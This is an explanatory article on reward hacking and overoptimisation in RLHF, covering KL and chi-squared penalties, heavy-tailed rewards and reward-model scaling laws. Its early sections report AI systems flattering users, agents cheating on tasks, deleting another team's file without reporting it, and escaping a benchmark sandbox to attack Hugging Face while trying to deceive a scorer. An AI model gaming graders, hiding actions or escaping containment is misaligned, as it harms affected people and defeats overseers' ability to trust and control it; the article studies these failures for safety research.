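OpenAI released the update after its automated evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision.

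A human adviser who flatters every client may please them at first but will lose their trust when the advice turns out badly. A thumbs-up given straight after an answer cannot reflect that later loss of trust. OpenAI similarly said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

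The episode shows that a badly chosen reward can affect a widely used product while the usual measures look good. It is weaker evidence about long searches against a fixed reward model, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including the data and how it used the model's memory of past conversations, and described its explanation as an early assessment.

### Cheating by finished agents

More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. One test uses AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as running commands. It gives them ordinary tasks that they can also complete by cheating. The test covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

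*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates for individual models are imprecise. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan (2026) said in its launch announcement that it pays for the public tests itself and has full editorial control, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

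Gray Swan tests finished agents on tasks and does not train a policy against a reward model, so its figures cannot show how much of the cheating came from such training or how often such training produces cheating. They do show that current models differ widely in how readily they take a forbidden shortcut. Even among Google's models, the newer Gemini 4 models cheated at rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

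The tests also include actions that would have negative consequences for a person. Faisal describes an agent asked to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion. An employee who did the same would have to answer to the other team.

In a more serious case outside these tests, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. A person who broke into another company's systems for a better test score would risk prosecution, but the agents faced no such risk. OpenAI's legal exposure could influence their training only if the company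 built it into the objective.

Agents that will do this for a score are not necessarily hostile in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, often cheated when working for a grade. On requests unrelated to grading, it behaved no worse than the regular model and refused, for instance, to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. Faisal's summary of Anthropic's August research omits this qualification and says that the cheating carried over into more serious misalignment.

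Training does not always make a model seek its grader's approval, either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used Olmo 3 to repeat an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The method uses invented documents to teach each version what its grader likes and what someone else, such as its users, likes, and then measures whom the model tries to please. The original experiment found that reinforcement learning shifted the model towards pleasing the grader, but vigji did not find this shift in Olmo 3.

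## Can a KL penalty stand in for the missing manipulation cost?

A KL penalty discourages strange outputs that nobody listed in advance, much as the fear of looking ridiculous restrains an applicant. If it works as a manipulation cost, much of the theory of strategic classification should carry over to RLHF. However, the penalty applies to an average over outputs rather than to each one, it depends on how improbable an output is rather than how harmful, and the designer can lower it at any time.

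### The case for treating the penalty as a cost

The reward model usually scores a finished answer, while the KL penalty applies to each token. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty for each token is β times the difference between its log probability under the trained policy and under the base policy. These penalties add up to β times the answer's log ratio, so a developer can calculate the total penalty for any answer.

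She can also work out the policy's best response. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, give the standard formula for the optimal policy on each prompt:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(q, y)/β) / Z.

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy is therefore the base policy with each output reweighted by its score. Suppose the base policy has three possible answers to a prompt:

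| Answer | Score | Base policy | Optimal policy, β = 1 | Optimal policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 90% | 68% | 4% |
| Polished | 1 | 9.9% | 20% | 3% |
| Strange | 5 | 0.1% | 11% | 93% |

At β = 1 the strange answer stays fairly unusual despite its high score, but at β = 0.5 it takes over.

The formula contains something like a manipulation budget. If all scores lie within a range of width R, the optimal policy can make each output at most exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the base policy, which limits the increase in its log probability to R/β. A developer can keep R finite by clipping the scores, which means replacing any score outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range.

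The limit can be very loose, though. At Ouyang and colleagues' β of 0.02, a score range of 1 point gives a limit of 50 nats, which allows an output to become about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely. Without clipping, scores have no fixed maximum, so how far the policy can shift depends on how rare very high scores are.

### A limit on the average

Suppose that the chance of the base policy producing an output with a proxy reward above t is 1/t², for any t of at least 1. One output in 100 then scores above 10, and one in 100 million scores above 10,000. Now suppose a trained policy produces outputs above 10,000 one time in 1,000 and otherwise behaves like the base policy. This adds at least about 10 to the average proxy reward, because 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. The KL divergence is

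0.001 × ln(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.99999999) ≈ 0.0105 nats.

Each extreme output has become 100,000 times as likely, a log ratio of 11.5, but these outputs are so rare that they hardly affect the average. More extreme outputs make the same gain even cheaper:

| Proxy reward above | Chance under the base policy | Chance under the trained policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence, in nats |
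|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | At least about 10 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | At least about 10 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | At least about 10 | 0.00015 |

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Theorem 1) that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any ε above zero, some other reward distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the original of less than ε. Rewards are heavy-tailed if the chance of a reward above t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

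The proof follows the same steps as the example. Pick a threshold t and raise the chance of exceeding it to c/t, which adds about c or more to the mean. For large t, the divergence is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1/P),

where P is the original chance of exceeding t. If P is 1/t², the logarithm is 2 ln t, which grows much more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero. If P falls exponentially, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the divergence doesn't shrink.

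A Gaussian distribution has a much thinner tail. Raising its mean by g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2 nats, so a gain of 10 standard deviations requires at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally (Theorem 2) that if rewards are light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits the mean reward.

Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models trained on a score for the finished text. A model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it follows a heavy-tailed curve up to large enough values. With a true heavy tail, Z in the formula for the optimal policy would be infinite at every β, so no optimal policy would exist.

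Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for a policy with an arbitrarily high proxy reward and no more true reward than the base policy. In the example, 999 of every 1,000 outputs are the same as before, so the average true reward need not fall much, but the remaining output could be terrible. A KL limit of 2 nats does not rule out any individual output, whereas a manipulation budget of 2 rules out every change that costs more than 2, however few people would make it.

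Kwa and colleagues also showed that training can find such a policy. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often "the" appeared. The training program adjusted the penalty to target a KL of 0.5. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it wrote "the" over and over and the proxy reward passed 1 billion, which clipping the rewards would have prevented.

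### When the penalty is enough

Kwa and colleagues also proved a positive result, Theorem 4, for a proxy reward V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true reward rises without limit as β approaches zero.

The reason is easiest to see with Gaussian distributions. The optimal policy multiplies each output's probability by exp((V + X)/β), or exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, V changes exactly as it would if the designer had optimised it directly. The mean of each part rises by its variance divided by β. If V has a standard deviation of 2 and X has a standard deviation of 1, the gains are 4/β and 1/β, so 80% of every increase in proxy reward comes from V.

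In practice, the errors are probably not independent of quality. Padding an answer, for example, may both raise the reward model's error and make the answer worse. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why other researchers have seen overoptimisation with reward models whose scores look light-tailed.

They also show that it isn't enough for errors to be light-tailed and to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose V follows a standard Gaussian distribution. Outputs with V between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The very highest proxy rewards then nearly always belong to mediocre outputs with large errors, so selecting for them cannot push the average true reward above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because among mediocre outputs the better ones need slightly less luck.)

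Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study a similar effect in problems with right and wrong answers. Their method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose scores are Gaussian and right answers score higher on average, but wrong answers vary more. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one when n is around

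exp(d²/(2s²)),

where d is the difference in average score and s is the difference in standard deviation. If right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, this happens at about 3,000 answers. Picking the best of 3,000 moves the distribution at most about 7 nats from the base policy. Beyond that point, more selection makes the chosen answer worse, although every tail is light.

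*Whether or Where?* (2026) ranks the source with the heaviest tail as the most likely explanation for an extreme score, followed by the one with the widest spread and then the one with the highest true reward.

### What tails do reward models have?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and one called Starling 7B-alpha. The Starling model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately Gaussian, and the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens did too. The Starling model's scores for random strings were ambiguous, but texts written by a language model are more relevant to RLHF than random strings are.

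Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so Kwa and colleagues also used an optimiser to search for token strings that the Starling model scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts, and its log probability under Llama was −1,339.7. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) ≈ 13.35 nats,

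and would gain 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33) ≈ 0.026 in average reward. (The published calculation has the wrong sign on both the log probability and the base reward, but its totals match these values.) For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could restrict itself to the best 1.6 in a million of its ordinary outputs. With Gaussian scores, that would raise the average by nearly 5 standard deviations. The experiment therefore found no sign of the cheap, extreme rewards that Theorem 1 requires.

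Later measurements mostly agree. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found that scores for answers to a single prompt fitted a mixture of two Gaussians for all three reward models it used. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the upper tail of Skywork-Reward-V2's scores closely followed a Gaussian in two examples of 5,000 samples each. Zhang and colleagues also describe widely used open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

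None of this rules out a heavy tail further out. If only one output in a million came from a heavy-tailed source, a sample of 16,000 would have less than a 2% chance of including one. The search for high-scoring strings is also a limited test, because it measured the KL divergence needed to produce one exact string. A trait that many strings share, such as gibberish in the middle of a long text, is far more probable than any single example of it, so producing it takes far fewer nats of KL divergence.

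Tail estimates can also err in the other direction. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied toxicity scores instead of reward models. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index, a measure of heaviness, by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou also found that scores confined between 0 and 1 looked heavy-tailed but turned out to have light tails when he transformed them to an unbounded scale. He points out that Kwa and colleagues did not run the stability checks his protocol requires.

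Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy tails can make a KL penalty fail badly, but they did not find such tails. They also doubted that the errors are independent, which is more worrying in practice because dependent errors can cause harm even when all the tails are light.

### Improbable outputs and harmful ones

KL divergence depends only on how likely outputs are under the two policies. If the base policy flatters the user in one answer in five, a policy that always flatters, and otherwise writes as before, has a divergence of ln 5, or 1.6 nats. If the base policy solves a certain hard problem one time in a thousand, a policy that always solves it has a divergence of 6.9 nats, so its penalty is more than four times as large. At β = 0.02, the penalty for constant flattery is 0.03 points, so training favours it if it raises the average reward by more than that.

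A manipulation cost doesn't measure harm either, since buying books hurts nobody. But in the theory, the cost only has to keep undeserving applicants from reaching features that the rule accepts. A KL penalty would likewise have to penalize every bad output with a high score by more than the extra score it earns. The penalty is too small to do this for common faults such as flattery, because they are close to the base policy.

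*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a genuine part and a spurious part. The optimal policy reweights outputs by the exponential of the total reward divided by the penalty coefficient, so a point of spurious reward makes an output more likely by the same factor as a point of genuine reward. In an appendix example, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

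### A price the designer can lower

A developer can lower β with one line of code, and she has a reason to, because the penalty discourages genuine improvement as well as manipulation. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β automatically to keep the divergence from the base policy near a target. When the divergence is below the target, this adjustment lowers β, which weakens the penalty on manipulation.

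The penalty can also become weaker without any change in β. In the formula for the optimal policy, only the ratio of score to β matters, so doubling the gaps between scores has the same effect as halving β. Suppose a developer retrains a reward model, and its prediction of how often people would prefer one answer to another rises from 82% to 95%. The gap between the two answers' scores has then doubled from 1.5 to 3. If all the gaps in the three-answer example doubled, the probability of the strange answer would rise from 11% to 93%.

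Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a weak KL penalty can fail to prevent reward hacking. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, using a KL coefficient of 0.001. The proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. True reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a coefficient of 0.001 lets the optimal policy raise an output's log probability by up to 1,000 nats, which is almost no restriction. The experiment did not use a learned reward model, so it is better evidence about weak penalties than about reward models.

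### A penalty that comes with a guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, looked for a penalty that provably protects the true reward. They start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want under familiar behaviour. A proxy is ρ-correlated if it has a correlation of ρ > 0 with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking happens when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

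Their penalty uses chi-squared divergence. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, this is

χ² = average of π(y)/π₀(y) over outputs y from π, minus 1.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. An output that has become 100,000 times as likely counts as 11.5 in the KL average and 100,000 in the chi-squared average. The policy that raised the probability of a reward above 10,000 to 0.001 has a KL divergence of only 0.0105 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

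Measure all gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 then states that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and define the error as the proxy reward minus ρ times the true reward. The error then has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can change the mean of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base policy. The proxy gain is therefore ρ times the true gain plus a change in mean error of at most √((1 − ρ²) × χ²).

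This argument requires both rewards to have finite variance, but it doesn't require light tails or independent errors. It also requires that the policy never do anything the base policy would never do. The designer has to know ρ, which she can only estimate.

To see how much protection this gives, suppose ρ is 0.8, proxy rewards are Gaussian, and the trained policy keeps only the base policy's highest-scoring outputs.

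| Share of outputs kept | χ² | Proxy gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Best quarter | 3 | 1.27 | 1.04 | 0.29 |
| Best tenth | 9 | 1.76 | 1.80 | −0.06 |
| Best hundredth | 99 | 2.67 | 5.97 | −4.13 |

The guarantee is useful when selection is mild, but it disappears by the time the policy keeps only the best tenth. The true reward may still rise well beyond that point, because the bound allows for the worst errors consistent with the correlation.

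Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any correlation below 1, there are cases in which the bound never rises above zero, although some policy would improve both rewards. But the base policy has a bound of zero, so a designer who knows ρ and maximises the bound never ends up with less true reward than the base policy gives.

### Measuring visited situations

For systems that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to the situations the policy reaches as well as to its choices. In their simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the base policy at every moment, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They prove that, for a broad family of divergences, a penalty on choices alone cannot guarantee an improvement in general. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt,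 the two kinds of penalty are the same.

They compared the penalties in five settings:

- **Traffic:** the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. Without a penalty, self-driving cars block the on-ramps so that traffic on the motorway flows freely.
- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy ignores the political cost of some decisions.
- **Glucose:** the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin over the patient's health.
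- **Chatbot:** a small reward model supplies the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomatoes:** a robot waters plants in a simple grid, and the proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants look watered.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. For each penalty on visited situations, it shows the better of two versions. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

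| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL, choices only | χ², choices only | KL, visited situations | χ², visited situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −10.24 | −10.68 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as choices | Same as choices |
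| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 7.07 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the base policy. In the pandemic and glucose settings, policies trained with a penalty on choices did about as well as the base policy, while those trained with a penalty on visited situations did clearly better. Switching from KL to chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato setting. For the chatbot, the gap between the two was 0.13, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across KL runs, though the chi-squared runs were more consistent.

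These results also make all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because each figure uses the coefficient that gave the best true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose a coefficient without that information.

### How close is this to a manipulation budget?

Chi-squared divergence is still an average, but it leaves much less room for rare, extreme outputs. Suppose a developer sets each limit just high enough to let the policy keep only the better half of the base policy's outputs. Suppose also that a group of strange outputs has a combined probability of 1 in 100 million under the base policy.

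| What she limits | Limit | Highest possible probability of the strange outputs |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.69 nats | 4.8% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1 | 0.01% |
| The largest ratio π(y)/π₀(y) | 2 | 0.000002% |

A cap on the largest ratio between an output's probability under the trained policy and under the reference policy is the nearest equivalent to a manipulation budget, because it applies to each output separately. But the developer would have to check it for every possible text, which sampling cannot do. The cap also doesn't protect against faults that are already common, since flattery could rise from one answer in five to two in five.

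Rényi divergences are a family of measures that lie between KL divergence and a cap on the largest ratio. Each has an order α. The divergence equals KL divergence at α = 1 and ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio as α grows. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any α above 1, limiting the divergence also limits the gain in proxy reward, even under many heavy-tailed distributions, but this doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

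They tested the idea by raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power (keeping the sign), which preserves their order but makes the tails heavier. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With penalties of order 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. They saw the same pattern when they trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model with nonsensical token sequences. There, the model's scores also developed a heavier upper tail under the KL penalty, so a tail that looks light on ordinary text may not stay light during training.

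The comparison is not entirely fair because Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises, so the higher orders also imposed a stricter penalty. A larger β might have given the KL runs some of the same benefit.

### Prices for particular faults

Developers can also penalize a fault they already know about. If a developer deducts 0.01 points per token, 200 tokens of padding lose 2 points, and the policy gains from padding only if the reward model overrates it by more than 2 points. This penalty resembles a real manipulation cost more closely than a KL penalty does, because it applies in full to every output and no other output can offset it. But it covers only length, and it penalizes a useful long answer as much as a padded one of the same length. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes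 earlier work that trained a reward model to separate the effect of length from people's other preferences.

A penalty on disagreement among reward models needs no such list of faults. Suppose three reward models give a strange answer 9, 8 and 1, and all give an ordinary answer 5. The strange answer has the higher average, 6, but its scores have a standard deviation of 3.6. If the developer subtracts the standard deviation from the average, the strange answer gets 2.4 and the ordinary one still gets 5. Miao and colleagues cite two studies in which combining several reward models reduced reward hacking. Like Adv-RM, however, the penalty misses mistakes that all the models share.

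Miao and colleagues' own penalty measures how unusual each answer is inside the reward model. They train the reward model to compress each answer into a short internal description that keeps what matters for people's preferences, then penalise answers whose descriptions lie far from those of the base policy's answers. The policy can therefore choose improbable words freely as long as the answer's description stays close to those of the base policy's answers. Across 4 language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were consistently outliers, while normal answers from trained policies were not. An exploit can still escape the penalty if the reward model's description of it resembles that of an ordinary answer.

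Deng and colleagues restrict how the policy's parameters can change instead of adding a penalty. They first train briefly on clean examples, identify the main directions in which the parameters move, and then restrict reinforcement learning to those directions. In the experiment with the loophole, true reward was still between 0.510 and 0.529 after two passes through the data, compared with zero for ordinary training at the same KL coefficient. The method requires clean examples, and its protection weakens as the developer allows more directions. The policy avoided the loophole for all 400 steps with one direction, but for only about 200 with five or ten.

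## How far can a policy be optimised before the reward model stops helping?

A developer who limits KL divergence still has to choose the limit. If it is too low, the policy misses improvements that the reward model could have guided it towards, and if it is too high, the true reward falls. The right limit depends on how much the reward model has learned about people's preferences.

### The first overoptimisation curves

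Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall in detail in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of every run would have cost too much, so they replaced human judgements with scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold reward throughout.

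They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Best-of-n moves the distribution by about ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

Best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

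The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a is the initial rate of improvement and b is how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. For example, if a were 1 and b were 0.2, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall back to zero at 25 nats.

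Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right near the start of optimisation, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

A KL penalty raised the proxy reward that policies reached at a given divergence, but did not measurably raise the gold reward. It only made the gold reward settle earlier, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. It is compatible with Laidlaw and colleagues' finding that a penalised chatbot did better than an unpenalised one, because stopping early helps if further training would take the policy past the peak.

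Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. A developer who finds that best-of-n peaks at 6 nats therefore can't assume that she should stop reinforcement learning at 6 nats.

The same rise and fall in performance appears when there is no separate reward model to query. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that adjust a policy directly on a fixed set of human comparisons. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 as the judge. With loose KL limits, performance peaked after about a quarter of the data and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well. Overoptimisation can therefore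 happen without many thousands of queries to a reward model, though such queries may make it worse.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data improved the gold reward, but they found no simple formula for how much. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

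### How preference data limits the gain

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a formula that includes the amount of data. Its model is a simple selection problem over a large collection of possible responses. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each is suitable for a given prompt with probability p.

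The designer has the results of M comparisons between pairs of responses. She had to choose the pairs before knowing the rewards or the prompt. The base policy picks a suitable response without any information about rewards, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the base policy can be at most K. Aouad and colleagues prove that its gain over the base policy is at most

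σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The proof bounds the gain in two separate ways, and the smaller bound applies.

**The divergence limit.** A general inequality says that moving K nats from a distribution can raise the average of any quantity by at most K plus the logarithm of that quantity's average exponential under the original distribution. Apply it to t × (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. For a Gaussian reward the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so after dividing by t,

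gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

The best choice is t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). This explains why gold reward initially grows with the square root of the divergence.

**The data limit.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The designer knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one earns μ on average. The policy can do no better than picking the best suitable response from the comparisons. On average about 2pM of them are suitable, and the best of N Gaussian draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the option of choosing an unknown response, which gains nothing over μ on average.

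The parameter p represents how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another. If p is 1, every comparison is relevant to every prompt. If p is 0.001, only about one compared response in a thousand suits a given prompt, so most of the data doesn't help. The table gives the ceiling on the gain when σ is 1, and the divergence at which the two bounds meet.

| Comparisons, M | p | Highest possible gain | Divergence, in nats |
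|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 3.77 | 7.1 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 5.16 | 13.3 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 | 5.59 | 15.6 |
| 300,000 | 0.001 | 3.58 | 6.4 |

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, allowing more than 13.3 nats brings no benefit. Ten times as much data would raise the ceiling of 5.16 by only 0.43, and doubling the ceiling would take about 6 × 10²² comparisons.

The ceiling doesn't predict how well a designer will do, but Aouad and colleagues show that she can get reasonably close to it by choosing √(2M) responses and comparing every pair. With 300,000 comparisons, she can fully rank 774 responses, and the best is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. As M grows, the ratio of the ceiling to this method's result approaches √2. The same holds for noisy labels that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, although the designer may then need more data before the pattern appears.

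### Does the formula fit real reward models?

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used each one to choose among n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

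If the theory is right, this peak should grow in proportion to √(ln M), apart from a constant. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve of that shape explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. The √(ln M) curve explained 98.9% for the middle proxy and 97.2% for the largest. Adding noise that changed a third of the labels lowered the figure to about 95% or 96%. Reweighting the responses by the exponential of their scores, which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty, gave similar results.

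This is good evidence that returns to preference data diminish very quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well (99.0%), and slightly better with noisy labels. Each curve had a free starting point and slope, so the fits test the shape of the growth but barely test its predicted size. Choosing among 8,192 responses amounts to about 8 nats, well short of the 13.3 nats at which the ceiling applies when p = 1. The researchers added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so 600 comparisons covered only two prompts, and part of the improvement may have come from more varied prompts.

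A more basic difficulty is that the theory leaves out generalisation from one text to another. The researchers used each response in only one comparison. In the theory, such data would be nearly useless, since the winner of one comparison is on average only 0.56σ better than the mean, and comparing more pairs would not help to find a better winner. The real proxies kept improving because they generalised. If good answers have features in common, a few comparisons can provide information about answers that nobody compared, and the gain could exceed the theoretical ceiling. The formula is therefore a promising description of how reward models behave, but its proof does not guarantee anything about them.

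### From a plateau to a decline

The bound levels off when the data runs out, but it never falls. Overoptimisation, in which a policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, also cannot occur with the ideal proxy that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof. That proxy assigns each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response nobody compared gets the average score, μ. The average proxy reward therefore equals the average true reward under any policy.

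Further optimisation makes a policy's answers worse only if the reward model overrates some bad answers. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways the true reward can change as n increases in best-of-n sampling. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They prove in Theorem 1 that any bounded, non-negative true reward changes direction at most once.

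The theorem is too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. If the answer with the highest proxy score is chosen, the average true reward is 0.40 for a single answer, 0.61 for the best of 3, 0.05 for the best of 45 and 0.63 for the best of 1,000. The theorem holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. A developer who doesn't know whether this condition holds cannot be sure that the first peak she finds is the highest.

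Khalaf and colleagues also give a method for finding the best n, but it needs a set of answers with known true rewards. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no such labels. It fits two Gaussian curves to the scores for a problem, assumes that the curve with the higher mean belongs to the right answers, and estimates when the top-scoring wrong answer will outscore the top-scoring right one. If wrong answers score higher on average, the rule swaps the two groups.

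Another option is soft best-of-n, which relies less on the highest score by picking an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Selecting from more candidates had favoured actions with overestimated scores. Softer selection helped only modestly, and no single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

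### What the evaluator knows and what the agent can afford

A manipulation budget limits exam candidates regardless of what records the school has. In Aouad and colleagues' model, by contrast, the useful amount of optimisation depends on the evaluator's data, through M and p. Nothing stops the policy at that point, so the developer has to know where the limit is and enforce it.

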